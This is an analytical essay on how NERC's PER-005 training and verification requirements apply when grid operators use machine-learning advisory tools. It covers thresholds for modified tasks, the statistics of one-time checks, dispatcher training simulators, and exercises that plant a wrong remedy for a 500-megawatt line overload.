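Machine learning for load, wind and solar forecasts is also well past the experimental stage. In the National Renewable Energy Laboratory report *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) observed that many utilities had run their own projects on problems such as energy forecasting, though many others had avoided the technology because of the expertise and money it takes. A CIGRE working group selected renewable forecasting as one of five use cases in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, based on their maturity and the industry's interest in them.

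A better forecast is unlikely to change a task list. In PJM's Task 1, the operator starts with "the daily load and weather forecast", whatever method produced it. One of the task's objectives is for operators to identify how actual and forecast weather affect the load forecast. A trainer could use that objective to teach when a machine-learning forecast is likely to be wrong, without adding to the list.

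The evidence for alarm summaries is thinner. CIGRE's five use cases include an assistant for managing alarms and writing reports, and another for managing congestion, which is the closest of the five to a tool that ranks remedies for overloads. But CIGRE describes all five as applications that "are or can be used" in an operator's workflow, which mixes tools already in use with possible ones. Its survey of 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, dates from late 2022 and early 2023, too early to describe control rooms in 2026.

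ERCOT distinguishes more carefully between tools in use and tools in development. Its staff use fixed rules to check real-time market prices for anomalies, most of which come from bad input data, and ERCOT reports that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. A machine-learning replacement for these rules was still in development in August 2025. The errors are in market prices, not in advice to a System Operator about which power plant to call, but they show that a wrong result can look normal for months even to people who are checking for errors.

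Language-model assistants are found mostly in research and planning. In a review, ERCOT lists real-time decision support as a potential use, in which a model would suggest adjustments and recommend emergency actions such as cutting off customers. It also warns that the models' probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. Choi and colleagues describe eGridGPT, a system their laboratory is developing for grid operators. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission was funding AI tools to support operators in real time. This funding reflects the government's goals for the technology and is not evidence that operators already use it.

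The tools with the clearest record of use therefore analyze information, while tools that would recommend a specific action appear mainly in plans and prototypes. The public record could well lag behind practice, since NERC's 2024 white paper found AI already in some control rooms and utilities don't have to announce their software. Still, most companies probably have time to decide how to treat a ranking or drafting tool before they depend on one.

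### How much change makes a modified task

Under the February 2025 edition of PJM's Manual 40, a reliability-related task counts as new or significantly modified when, among other examples, "new tools or procedures (or updates)" affect whether operators complete it successfully. Operators then need to be verified again. Routine tool updates do not count, nor do changes that are insignificant or unrelated to completing the task. The next proposed revision, described in PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2026), affects only a different section.

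Under PJM's rule, a tool can modify a task even if the required result stays the same. The rule doesn't bind companies outside PJM, and NERC has not adopted it. PJM and the subcommittee decide whether a broad task has changed, but each utility decides for its company-specific tasks, which are the ones most likely to involve its own software.

A strict threshold would count a task as modified once a tool reaches level 3 on the scale of automation, where it begins to narrow the operator's choices. The new steps in the table are the best argument for this threshold. An operator whom the company verified before the tool arrived has shown that he can relieve an overload, but not that he can tell when a ranking is unreliable. NERC's test for reworded tasks, in its draft audit worksheet, indirectly supports the strict threshold. PJM uses a similar test in its revision history, where it dismisses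 several wording changes because they did not affect "how the task is completed", but a ranking tool does affect this.

A strict threshold creates a lot of work if it also covers updates. ERCOT says that machine-learning models need continuous tuning because the grid keeps changing. A company with 40 operators and four new versions a year would have to do 160 verifications a year for a single task. It might postpone useful updates, or make verification too brief to show whether operators can do the task.

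Under a loose threshold, a task would count as modified only at level 5, where the software carries out the action after approval, or when the required result changes. This fits NERC's habit of defining tasks by their results, and it keeps the task list stable. But it relies on the assumption that an operator who can do the work unaided can also supervise a tool that does part of it. That is doubtful, because a person can be good at finding remedies and still be inclined to accept one that someone else has found. A loose threshold would also not count the task as modified by the drafting tool at level 4, even though three of the eight original steps have become checks by that level.

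Neither threshold works well for updates, because an update can change when a tool makes mistakes without changing its level. Suppose a new version of the ranking tool handles transformer outages correctly but misjudges hot afternoons, which the old version got right. The tool is still at level 3 and its screen looks the same, but operators now need to doubt it under different conditions. PJM's test of whether a change affects successful completion would cover this update if the company knew that the tool's errors had changed.

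The most defensible rule combines the strict threshold for new tools with PJM's test for updates. A company would treat the overload task as modified when it first gives operators a ranked list and expects them to use it. After that, it would verify operators again only if an update changed what they had to check. A new forecasting method would not normally count as a modification, because the operator still makes the whole decision, and neither would an optional program that hardly anyone opens.

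A company that wanted to remove the doubt could add its own task in PJM's format: "Given a ranked list of remedies for an overload, test the selected remedy in the EMS before issuing an instruction." An operator who did this badly could make the overload worse, so the task would meet PJM's definition of reliability-related. Once the task was on the list, the company would have to base training on it and verify that its operators could perform it, whichever reading of R1 was correct.

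## What a one-time verification shows about an operator

R3 requires a company to verify once that each operator can perform every task it assigns to him. If the company adds or modifies a task, it must verify him on that task within six months. R3 sets no pass mark, minimum number of trials or expiry date. An operator who passed all his tasks in 2016, when PER-005-2 took effect, needs no further verification in 2026 if those tasks have stayed the same.

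R3 also doesn't require the check to come before the operator does the task on shift. An operator may have relied on a new advisory tool for almost six months before anyone tests whether he can tell when it is wrong.

### Evidence and penalties

NERC accepts check sheets, test results and other records of capability as evidence. These records don't have to show how the supervisor tested the operator or how many attempts the operator needed. A sheet that reads "relieve an overload, March 4" looks the same whether the operator worked out a remedy himself or took the first one on the tool's list.

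Puget Sound Energy, a utility in Washington State, voted against PER-005-1 in 2008 partly because it didn't know what "verify" meant. It worried that auditors would expect simulator results. In NERC's *Consideration of Comments on Initial Ballot* (2008), the drafters replied that companies may use a simulator for verification but aren't required to, and that each company determines its own process.

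In the penalty table, a company's grade depends on the share of its operators whom it has verified on all their assigned tasks. For a company with 40 operators, the bands are as follows.

| Operators verified on all their tasks | Share of the 40 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | No violation |
| 36 to 39 | 90% to 97.5% | Moderate |
| 28 to 35 | 70% to 87.5% | High |
| 27 or fewer | 67.5% or less | Severe |

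For a company with 40 operators, having 37 verified is a moderate violation, 35 a high one and 27 a severe one. Because the table counts people and not checks, a company that misses fewer checks can get a worse grade. Suppose each operator has 20 tasks, which makes 800 checks. If five operators each lack one check, the company has done 795 of the 800, but only 35 operators count as verified and the violation is high. If one operator lacks all 20, the company has done only 780, but 39 operators count as verified and the violation is moderate.

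Missing the six-month deadline on a new or modified task is a high violation. The table's entry for this violation has no percentage bands, so on a literal reading, one late operator out of 40 is enough to trigger it. The table has no entry for a test that was too easy.

### What one pass proves

A supervisor might test an operator by giving him an overload and a ranked list of remedies, the first of which would make the overload worse. If the operator rejects that remedy, he passes, but a single pass doesn't show how often he would catch wrong advice on shift.

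If every trial is equally hard and no trial affects another, an operator who catches wrong advice with probability *p* will catch it *n* times in a row with probability *p* to the power *n*. The lowest detection rate consistent with *n* catches in *n* trials, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this expression equal 0.05. For a single trial that value is 5 percent, so one pass can't rule out an operator who catches only one wrong recommendation in 20.

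The operator needs 29 successes in a row to support a success rate of 90 percent, because 0.9^28 is 0.052, just above the 0.05 threshold, and 0.9^29 is 0.047, just below it.

| Successes in a row | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence | Time at 20 minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 55% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 14 | 81% | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 29 | 90% | 9 hours 40 minutes |
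| 59 | 95% | 19 hours 40 minutes |

Giving 40 operators 29 trials each would take almost 387 hours for one task. If the company allowed one miss per operator, each operator would need 46 trials, or 15 hours 20 minutes, to support the same 90 percent figure.

The 5 percent is a minimum, not an estimate of the operator's ability. A supervisor who has worked beside him for years has other reasons to think well of him, but she had those reasons before the test, and one pass adds little to them.

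A long test that allows no misses can fail good operators. Someone who catches 95 percent of wrong advice has only a 23 percent chance of getting through 29 trials without a miss. Even at 99 percent, one operator in four would fail.

A short test with retakes errs the other way, by passing operators who often miss wrong advice. If all 40 operators catch wrong advice half the time, about 20 would pass on the first attempt. If the rest could try up to twice more and learned nothing in between, about 35 would eventually pass. R3 doesn't limit the number of attempts.

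With one trial per operator, a company learns much more about its training than about any individual. If all 40 operators pass one trial each, the company can conclude with 95 percent confidence that their average detection rate is at least 93 percent. This holds even if some operators are better than others, provided that one operator's result doesn't influence another's. The 40 trials take 13 hours 20 minutes in total. The results would be good evidence for the yearly evaluation under R1, but they can't identify a weak operator, and R3 concerns each operator individually.

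### Why shift work differs from the test

Real trials are not independent. An operator who has just caught a wrong recommendation will look harder at the next one, so a second success is weaker evidence than the first. If the instructor explains the error afterwards, the operator also knows what to look for. The first crew to take the exercise will also talk to the second, which can affect the second crew's results.

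The tool's errors also differ in how easy they are to catch. A remedy that visibly raises the loading is easier to catch than a ranking of the next day's dangers that omits the worst one. Suppose an operator catches 98 percent of bad remedies and 20 percent of omissions. On a test with nine bad remedies for each omission, he would catch about 90 percent of the errors. If the two errors turned out to be equally common on shift, he would catch 59 percent. His ability would be the same, but the test contained too few of the errors he tends to miss. Choosing the right mix for the test requires knowing how the tool fails, which a company with a new tool usually doesn't know.

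Operators who expect a test also have good reason to be more alert. They know that an instructor chose the overload for a purpose, they probably have no other calls to answer, and they can easily guess that the tool's list may contain a planted error. On shift, the same operators may have accepted 50 sound recommendations in a row and have a second problem on another screen. Passing an announced test is therefore better evidence that operators can find an error when they look for one than that they will look for one on shift.

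Trainers can reduce this effect by hiding the wrong advice among good advice. They need the good advice anyway, since an operator who rejected every recommendation would otherwise score 100 percent. But if one recommendation in ten is wrong, an operator has to work through 290 to see 29 wrong ones, which takes 96 hours 40 minutes at 20 minutes each. A faster method is to put one wrong recommendation into an exercise that appears to be about something else, and to use a different error for each crew.

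### Three ways to verify

Under NERC's guidelines, a company can assess a learner in training or on the job, usually by watching him on shift, questioning him, or scoring him in a simulated scenario. All three methods can work for an ordinary task, such as giving an instruction to a power plant and having the dispatcher repeat it. They differ much more in how well they test whether he can catch wrong advice.

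| Method | What the assessor sees | Main weakness for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Observation on shift | Real work with real distractions | The tool may not err while the assessor is there |
| Oral questioning | What the operator knows about the tool | The question itself hints at an error |
| Scored simulator scenario | The response to a planted error | The operator may expect it |

An assessor on shift can't plant a bad recommendation, because the operator might follow it on the live grid. The assessor has to wait for the tool to make a mistake and then recognize it. If the tool is wrong in 2 percent of overloads and the operator handles three overloads a shift, a wrong recommendation comes up about once in 17 shifts.

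Oral questioning is the fastest of the three and can cover a dozen conditions in the 20 minutes that one scenario takes. It can show that an operator knows the tool is unreliable when a certain transformer is out of service. But a supervisor who asks, "What would you do if the top remedy raised the loading?" has already pointed out the problem, so the answer doesn't show whether the operator would have noticed it himself.

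Of the three methods, only a simulated scenario lets the assessor choose what goes wrong and watch how the operator responds. It is therefore the best method for assessing this skill, if the company can run the advisory tool, or a convincing imitation of it, in the simulator.

Two assessors can still watch the same scenario and disagree. NERC's guidelines recommend measurable or observable standards, partly so that employees and supervisors agree on the objective of a task. Both assessors can read a final loading of 492 megawatts, but it is harder to judge whether the operator recognized bad advice. If he skips the first remedy and takes the second, he may have seen the error, or he may just prefer dealing with the second plant. The scoring sheet should therefore require a visible action, such as testing the first remedy in the EMS and telling the assessor why he rejected it.

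A company can measure agreement by having two instructors score the same recordings, but the raw percentage can mislead. In an invented example, two instructors score 40 operators. Both pass 34 and both fail one. The first instructor alone fails three others, and the second alone fails two. They agree on 35 of the 40, or 87.5 percent, but two instructors who passed operators at random, at the same rates, would agree 84 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, is 0.22 here, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The instructors agree on one of the six operators whom at least one of them fails.

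PER-005-2 doesn't require this comparison or any check on the people who sign the sheets. The first draft of PER-005-1, from 2006, would have required companies to verify that the people who develop or deliver training are competent. According to NERC's *System Personnel Training Standard Drafting Team Meeting* (2007), the drafters removed that requirement after the first round of comments. A supervisor can still certify that his operators can spot the tool's errors even if he can't spot them himself.

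### When the tool changes after the test

A company verifies its operators on the overload task in January, then retrains the tool on newer data in April. The screen looks the same, and the wording on the task list hasn't changed: "Given a ranked list of remedies, bring the line back within its limit." Does R3 require the company to verify everyone again within six months?

R3 arguably doesn't cover retraining a tool, because it applies when a company modifies a task. If every retraining counted as a modification, a company whose tool updates itself continuously couldn't say when the six months for verifying its operators began.

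The argument for verifying the operator again is that he now needs different knowledge. If the tool now makes its errors on hot afternoons instead of during transformer outages, as in the earlier example, nobody has tested him on the new errors. FERC's summary of PER-005-1 in Order No. 742, printed in the Federal Register (2010), gives this argument some support because it describes verifying operators again "when program content is modified", which is broader than a change to a task. If the company rewrote its course to cover hot afternoons, the program's content would have changed even though the task list had not.

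That phrase comes from FERC's description of the standard, not from the standard itself, so it can't override the word "task" in R3. The drafters didn't settle the question either. Puget Sound Energy had also asked how large a modification must be before the six-month rule applies, because verification for minor changes would be hard to fit into training schedules. NERC gave no threshold and answered only that each company sets its own process.

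As with PJM's rule on tool updates, the better reading is that a known change in the tool's errors starts the six months, but retraining the tool doesn't by itself. A company can often detect such a change before the new version goes live. It could run both versions on 500 past overloads and have an engineer look for a pattern in the cases where their top remedies differ. If the new errors cluster on hot afternoons, operators need to hear about it before their next shift, even if R3 allows more time.

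Six months is also too long for a tool that changes quickly. Suppose a company puts out a new version every quarter and treats each as a modification. The January version's deadline falls in July, but the April version replaces it first, so the company never has to verify anyone on the January version while it is in use. It could meet every deadline with one round of verifications in late June and another in late December. For the company with 40 operators, that would halve the 160 verifications a year, but the operators would spend most of the year working with versions they hadn't been verified on.

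Whichever reading an auditor adopts, a check sheet for such a task should record the tool's version and the error the operator faced, so that someone reading it two years later can tell what the signature covers.

### Whether one baseline is enough

According to NERC, verification under R3 lets a company create "a baseline from which to assess training needs". On this view, a company that properly carries out its continual training and evaluation under R1 will keep learning what its operators can do, so a second rule on verification would only duplicate that work.

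Operators must also maintain the certificate that NERC's *PER-003-2* requires. In NERC's *Consideration of Comments on 4th Draft of System Personnel Training Standard* (2008), the ISO/RTO Council, which represents regional grid operators, opposed mandatory simulator training and argued that certification is the way to test operators' knowledge of emergencies. This argument is weak for advisory tools because an industry-wide certificate can't show whether an operator knows the faults of their own company's software.

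The time required is a better argument against repeating the verification. Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, told NERC that two years was too short to identify its tasks and verify its operators on them, given the time operators had available. PP&L, a Pennsylvania utility, feared that documenting every step would take trainers away from training. Verifying 40 operators on 20 tasks every year, at 20 minutes per task, would take about 267 hours a year. It also wouldn't prove very much. A second pass raises the detection rate that the results support from 5 to 22 percent, and ten passes in ten years would raise it only to 74 percent, assuming that the operator's skill stayed constant.

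But periodic checks are useful mainly because people fail them. If an operator's detection rate has slipped to 50 percent, a yearly trial has a 50 percent chance of exposing the problem the first time and an 87.5 percent chance within three years. A single verification from 2016 can't expose a later decline. An operator who rarely sees wrong advice gets little practice at catching it and may lose the skill, at a rate that depends on the skill and the practice.

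NERC's description of a systematic approach to training also supports repeated checks. In its 2014 petition, NERC wrote that the approach determines each operator's competency levels, finds the gaps and addresses them through a training plan. A ten-year-old result doesn't show an operator's current gaps. Continual training doesn't necessarily reveal them either, since a company can use attendance records alone to show that it delivered a course.

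Earlier drafts of the standard included yearly requirements. The 2006 draft called for yearly refresher training on tasks that are critical but rare, and catching a tool's bad advice fits that description. In August 2007, NERC proposed that companies compare acceptable with actual performance at least once a year, for each position rather than each person. The same draft required companies to verify each operator but didn't say how often. The version NERC adopted dropped the yearly comparison and required verification "at least one time".

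Other rules for the power industry give more weight to rarely used skills. CPUC, the California utility regulator, published a training standard for maintenance staff that calls for continuing training on equipment changes and on difficult or seldom-used skills. Certified operators at the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities have had to take yearly examinations on abnormal procedures and emergencies.

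A one-time check is defensible for tasks that operators perform every week in front of colleagues, who would soon notice a lapse. It is much less defensible for spotting wrong advice. Operators seldom have to do this, a failure leaves no trace if it happens to cause no harm, and the task changes whenever the tool's errors change. A company could keep the one-time check for most tasks on its list and test each operator once a year with a planted error, unannounced and different for each crew. For 40 operators, this would take 13 hours 20 minutes, the same as a single round of trials.

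## How dispatcher training simulators work and what they can rehearse

An instructor can deliberately give dispatchers bad advice only on a simulated grid. R4 of PER-005 makes some companies train their operators on one, but it exempts many others and doesn't require the simulation to include any of the control room's software.

### Who must use simulation technology

R4 applies only to companies with IROL responsibilities. The 500-megawatt line in the earlier examples would bring a company under R4 if an overload could set off cascading outages, because the line would then have an IROL, but not if an overload could damage only the line itself.

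Once a company has IROL responsibilities, R4 covers every operator the company trains under R1 or R2, including those who never handle the facility in question. It doesn't cover the company's support staff or the central dispatchers of Generator Operators. Companies without IROL responsibilities can still buy a simulator or rent time on one, and their own analysis may call for it, but an auditor can't cite them under R4 if they don't.

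In comments to NERC on a draft, United Illuminating joined the Bureau of Reclamation in opposing the simulation requirement for Transmission Owners. Both argued that local staff receive instructions in an emergency. That argument is fair for staff who carry out switching orders word for word, but weaker for staff whose advisory tool may recommend a remedy before the Transmission Operator calls.

The technology can be "a simulator, virtual technology, or other technology that replicates the operational behavior" of the grid. NERC's guidelines link to two university pages for definitions of simulation but set no minimum level of detail. A tabletop exercise probably doesn't qualify, because it involves no technology that replicates the grid. NERC's continuing education program is more lenient. Its manual counts tabletop exercises as training simulations, according to *High Value Opportunities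 to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021).

R4 refers only to the behavior of the grid, so a simulator with generic screens can satisfy it. The company doesn't have to reproduce its own EMS, let alone an advisory tool.

The evidence requirement is also light, since operators' records need only show that they completed training that included simulation technology. One simulated event in a day of lectures would meet it. The penalty table's only grade for R4 is severe, which applies if a company fails to provide the training or misses the 12-month deadline. A group commenting as ACES asked NERC to grade violations by the share of operators trained, but NERC kept the single grade. If one operator out of 40 misses the course, the auditor can find only a severe violation or no violation.

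### From the grid model to the score sheet

A dispatcher training simulator connects a model of the power system to a copy of the control room's software, so the operator works at familiar screens while a computer simulates the grid. *Operator training simulator*, the final report of a project by Empros Systems International and three partners, describes how to build one by extending an existing energy management system. The partners designed theirs to train operators in normal operations, emergencies and restoration after a blackout.

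The power system model contains the lines, transformers, breakers, power plants and customer demand. The computer calculates the flow on every line and the voltage at every substation from the position of each breaker, the output of each plant and the demand at each substation. A typical training model repeats this calculation every second or every few seconds. Between calculations, demand follows its daily curve and the power plants move toward their new output at a realistic rate. If the operator opens a breaker, the next calculation shows the power taking other paths.

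The simulator then converts these results into measurements. Real meters report every few seconds with small errors, and some fail. If the calculated flow is 540 megawatts, the simulator can send that exact value, add noise so the screen shows 537 and then 542, or freeze the meter at its last reading.

The copy of the EMS processes these measurements as it would real ones. It estimates the state of the grid, tests what would happen if equipment failed, and sounds alarms. When the operator orders a breaker to open, the command goes back to the grid model.

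The instructor can use a separate console to trip a line at minute 10, raise demand by 5 percent or pause the exercise. He also plays the people on the telephone, such as power plant staff and operators at neighboring companies. He can return to a saved moment so that two crews face the same overload.

The simulator logs each command and the state of the grid for scoring, and the instructor adds what the log can't capture, such as what was said on a telephone call. Instructors can use the log to measure how large an overload was and how long it lasted, as well as whether the operator cleared it. Suppose a line with a 500-megawatt limit is carrying 540 megawatts. If one operator acts at once and brings the flow steadily down to the limit in 16 minutes, the line accumulates 320 megawatt-minutes of overload. If another operator hesitates for 10 minutes and then does the same, it accumulates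 720.

According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, companies prefer these simulators to other kinds of exercise because they are the most realistic. But many companies find them hard to maintain, since someone has to write the exercises and keep the model working. Most exercises also make everyone follow the same script, so the instructor can do little to make them harder for a veteran or easier for a trainee.

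### What the models leave out

A model that calculates steady flows every few seconds works well for an overloaded line, which heats up over minutes, but less well for faster events. The times below are rough.

| Event on the grid | Time it takes | In a model that recalculates every few seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Relays detect a short circuit and open breakers | A fraction of a second | The instructor usually scripts the outcome |
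| Power plants swing against one another | Seconds | Usually missing |
| Frequency falls after a power plant trips | Seconds | One average value for each connected area, at best |
| Power plants respond to the lower frequency | Several seconds to half a minute | Approximate |
| A line heats up under an overload | Minutes | The model tracks the flow that causes it |

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI gives the example of a simulator that models line trips but not frequency relays. These relays automatically disconnect some customers when frequency falls too far, so that the remaining power plants can supply the rest.

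A rough calculation shows why the omission matters. Just after a power plant trips, frequency falls at a rate of about *f* × *P* / (2 × *H* × *S*), where *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the lost output, *S* is the capacity of the plants still running and *H* is their inertia constant, a measure in seconds of the energy stored in their rotating machinery. Suppose a separated part of the grid loses a 100-megawatt plant, and the remaining plants have a capacity of 1,000 megavolt-amperes and an inertia constant of four seconds. Frequency then falls at 60 × 100 / (2 × 4 × 1,000), or 0.75 hertz per second. Relays set to act at 59.5 hertz would cut off customers about two-thirds of a second after the trip, before the operator has read the first alarm.

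In the simulator without relays, all the customers stay connected and the frequency keeps falling until the plants respond or the operator cuts off customers. He practices a decision that the relays would already have made, instead of finding out how much load they have dropped and deciding when to reconnect it. The lines trip convincingly, so he has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

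The omission would also make an advisory tool that recommends which customers to cut off look more useful than it is, because in the simulator its advice would arrive in time to act on.

Dynamic simulators calculate these faster movements, but they need more computing power and more data about each power plant. A company that mainly wants to rehearse overloads can do without one. When operators rebuild a grid after a blackout, reconnecting too many customers at once can trip the only power plant running, so training on a model without realistic frequency behavior could teach them to go too fast. A 2024 CIGRE brochure on operator training included dynamic simulators as one of its nine topics, along with restoration using small local generators and high-voltage direct-current links.

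### What studies of simulator training have measured

The best argument for simulators is that operators can't learn some tasks on the job, and restoration is the clearest example. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that a person may go a whole career without performing certain high-impact tasks yet must remain able to do them.

*The uses of an operator training simulator for system restoration* describes three scenarios tried at Philadelphia Electric, the host utility for a simulator developed by EPRI. In the first, users restarted two separate parts of the grid without outside power and reconnected them. In the second, they restarted a hydroelectric station. In the third, they restarted a combustion turbine that supplied the power to start another generating unit. The paper presents preliminary simulator results along with the procedures, equipment models and potential problems, so it is mainly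 evidence that a simulator can reproduce these steps. Researchers would have to compare operators with and without this training to find out whether it makes them faster or safer.

Other researchers have tried to measure how operators think during an exercise. *Naturalistic Decision Making for Power System Operators* reports that transcripts of operators' conversations could be used to map their situation awareness at different points in a training scenario. Situation awareness has levels, from noticing a fact to understanding it to anticipating what comes next. In the overload example, an operator might notice that the line is carrying 540 megawatts, understand that a neighboring line has tripped, and anticipate that a certain remedy will make the situation worse. A companion paper of the same title describes how the researchers developed the method during a demonstration of a high-fidelity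 simulator in normal and emergency conditions.

This method could help train operators to handle wrong advice, because it can distinguish an operator who understood that a remedy was bad from one who happened to choose another. The researchers also see it as a framework for accelerating learning, but that claim needs different evidence, since a map of what operators understood during one exercise doesn't show that they learned faster.

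Pacific Northwest National Laboratory designed experiments to measure how two display tools, Graphical Contingency Analysis and Phasor State Estimator, affect operators' decisions. Such experiments measure performance directly, and they could test a training course instead of a display if every operator used the same display and only the training varied.

Trainee ratings are much easier to collect, and R1 accepts trainee feedback as evidence of the yearly evaluation. Suppose 40 operators rate a simulator course 4.6 out of 5, and their average time to relieve an overload falls from 22 minutes before the course to 21 minutes after it. The rating shows that they found the course worthwhile, which matters if the company wants them to take it seriously, but they have hardly become faster. Even the one-minute gain may come from having seen a similar exercise before.

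A fair test would randomly assign operators to take the course now or later, then give both groups the same unfamiliar overload. If the course raised the share who succeed from 60 to 80 percent, researchers would need about 80 operators in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A company with 40 operators can't run this test alone. No known public trial of this kind has used working System Operators. R4 therefore assumes that simulator practice improves the response to grid emergencies, which is plausible but has little direct evidence from control rooms.

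### Adding an advisory tool to the simulator

A simulator that reproduces only the EMS can train operators for the loss of an advisory tool, since the tool is already absent from the simulation. To train them to handle wrong advice, the company also needs the tool or a convincing imitation of it.

The best choice for the simulator is a copy of the advisory tool that operators use on shift, with the same version, settings and screens. If the live tool updates itself, trainers have to replace the copy periodically. They should also keep the copy from learning from the exercises and passing the results to the live tool, because simulated emergencies could change its advice on the real grid.

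Some tools will be easier to copy than others. Kroposki writes in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that NERC's cybersecurity rules currently allow no cloud service for grid operations. The design for eGridGPT, the laboratory prototype, therefore calls for a language model that runs on the company's premises, even on a laptop. A company could put a second copy of such a system beside its simulator. A tool that depends on live market data or a vendor's servers would take more work to copy.

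The copy also needs realistic inputs, which may include weather, forecasts, the outage schedule and measurements from the past day as well as flows and voltages. If an instructor runs a saved August afternoon in February and the tool still receives live weather, it combines summer demand with freezing temperatures, and its advice may be bad for a reason that would never occur on shift. If the saved case starts at 2 p.m. with no earlier measurements, the tool may give no advice.

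Even carefully prepared inputs can differ from the data the developers used to train the tool. Simulated measurements may be too clean, or demand may rise and fall too smoothly. The tool could then make mistakes in the simulator that it wouldn't make on the real grid.

An advisory tool may also do better in the simulator than on shift. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that realistic data on adverse grid conditions is scarce because such events are rare and companies treat much of their data as proprietary. A developer may fill the gap with simulated emergencies. If these come from a model similar to the company's simulator, the tool's training data will resemble the simulator more closely than the real grid.

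A company can check for both problems by replaying past events. It could reconstruct 50 real overloads in the simulator and compare the tool's top recommendation for each with the one the same version gave at the time. If the recommendations match in 48 cases, the simulated inputs are probably good enough for overloads of that kind. If only 30 match, operators are practicing with advice that often differs from what the tool would give them on the job. This test provides little evidence about rarer conditions, which instructors most want to rehearse.

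Instructors can produce wrong advice in at least three ways:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the tool's list with a scripted one | The instructor controls the error exactly | The details may not fit together, which gives the error away |
| Give the tool a false input, such as an open transformer marked as in service | The tool produces a consistent but wrong list | The error may not be one the tool makes with good data |
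| Find a condition in which the tool really errs | Operators practice on a genuine weakness | Someone has to search for it, and an update may remove it |

An instructor who uses a false input has to send it only to the tool. The operator checks the tool's advice mainly against the copy of the EMS, which would contain the same error if it also received the input.

The EMS may also be too reliable in training. If the simulated grid and the copy of the EMS use the same network model, every study the operator runs gives the right answer. On shift, a study can be wrong because of a bad meter or an out-of-date model. An instructor can teach operators that studies are fallible by occasionally giving the EMS a false reading while the tool's advice is sound.

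### A wrong remedy after two outages

The following script applies these ideas to the 500-megawatt line. The numbers are invented.

A large transformer has been out of service for maintenance since Monday, and the instructor tells the operator that the exercise is about bringing it back. In the first 10 minutes, the tool gives sound advice on two minor problems. Then a neighboring line trips, and the flow on the 500-megawatt line jumps to 540 megawatts. The line's emergency rating allows up to 575 megawatts for 30 minutes, so the operator has until minute 40 to bring the flow back down to 500.

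The tool displays five remedies in the usual layout. The top one is the familiar move of 120 megawatts from plant A to plant B, with a predicted flow of 492 megawatts. That prediction would be right if only the neighboring line were out, but the transformer is out too, and the flow rises to 552 megawatts.

The third remedy on the list is to move 200 megawatts of output from plant C to plant D. This is a larger shift, but it works. Every 100 megawatts moved lowers the flow on the line by 25 megawatts, so the flow would fall to 490 megawatts.

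The operator has several cues:

- The outage display shows both the transformer and the neighboring line out of service.
- An EMS study of the top remedy gives a flow of 552 megawatts, while the tool predicts 492.
- If the operator follows the tool, the loading doesn't fall. After 30 megawatts have moved, the line should be at 528 but is at 543.

The last cue is easy to misread. A rise of three megawatts could be meter noise, so the operator has to notice that the expected fall of 12 megawatts hasn't happened.

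The correct response is to confirm the overload and the time limit, test the top-ranked remedy in the EMS, and reject it. The operator then tests the alternatives, instructs plants C and D, has them repeat the instruction, and watches the loading. The operator also warns colleagues not to rely on the ranking while both pieces of equipment are out.

An operator who discovers the mistake late may not have time to correct it. The plants can change output by 10 megawatts a minute, so moving the 160 megawatts needed to bring the flow down to 500 takes 16 minutes. An operator who hasn't followed the bad advice can start as late as minute 24 and finish by minute 40. Suppose another operator starts the wrong remedy at minute 13. If he notices at minute 16 that the flow hasn't fallen as expected, and by minute 18 starts reversing the move and applying the right remedy, the line is back to 500 megawatts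 at minute 34. If he starts this correction only when the wrong remedy finishes at minute 25, the line is still carrying 502.5 megawatts at minute 40.

| What the instructor scores | Evidence | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the advice | Time of the EMS study in the log | Tests the top remedy before instructing a plant |
| Understands the error | The operator's explanation | Cites the double outage or the study result |
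| Relieves the overload | Flow in the simulator log | No more than 500 megawatts by minute 40 |
| Communicates | Recorded calls and the shift log | Has the plants repeat the instruction and warns colleagues about the tool |

The instructor should report the four results separately. An operator who happens to pick the third remedy will relieve the overload without checking anything. Another may run the right study and explain the error well but start too late. The two could get the same combined score, although they need different training.

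Cassiadoro and colleagues suggest that a more advanced simulator could recognize some of these weaknesses automatically. Their examples include adjusting power plants in a way that worsens an SOL violation, which the operator may be tempted to do in this script, and failing to open the displays needed for a decision. A log can capture both, but not whether the operator read the displays he opened.

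A second exercise should use the same overload and the same list, but with the transformer in service. The top remedy is then correct, and an operator who tests it should accept it. The instructor can compare the two exercises to see whether the operator is checking the advice or just rejecting it. Whether such practice changes how much operators rely on a tool is a separate question. To rehearse loss of the tool, the instructor can repeat the script and shut the tool down at minute 11.

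### Scenarios generated by AI

A good simulation script takes time to write, and operators soon learn the ones their company has. Software could help by finding unusual conditions, adjusting the difficulty or writing the story around an event.

Finding conditions is the most promising use, because the grid model can check the results. A network with 200 lines and transformers has 19,900 possible pairs of outages, far too many for an instructor to examine by hand. Kroposki lists automated outage studies among the uses of eGridGPT and cites a rate of 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes. At that rate, a computer could study all the pairs in about 10 hours. Trainers could run the advisory tool on every pair that causes an overload and keep the cases in which its top remedy makes the overload worse. They would then have examples of errors the tool actually makes, at least with simulated data. An ordinary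 program can list the pairs without AI, but AI could help select realistic combinations when there are too many to study.

Cassiadoro and colleagues propose a "Smart" simulator that would estimate a learner's expertise from his performance and make the exercise harder or easier. This would address the rigidity of existing scripts, but it would make operators' results harder to compare for verification. If one operator catches an obvious error and another misses a subtle one, the company can't tell who is better at catching errors unless it also knows how hard each error was to spot. A company could use adaptive exercises for practice and a fixed set for testing.

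A language model could write the rest of the exercise, including telephone calls, weather reports and shift notes. But it might describe events that sound plausible and could not happen on the grid, such as a power plant raising its output by 200 megawatts in one minute, or a normal voltage at a substation that has lost all its lines. An operator who dismissed the tool's advice because these events made no sense would appear to have passed the exercise.

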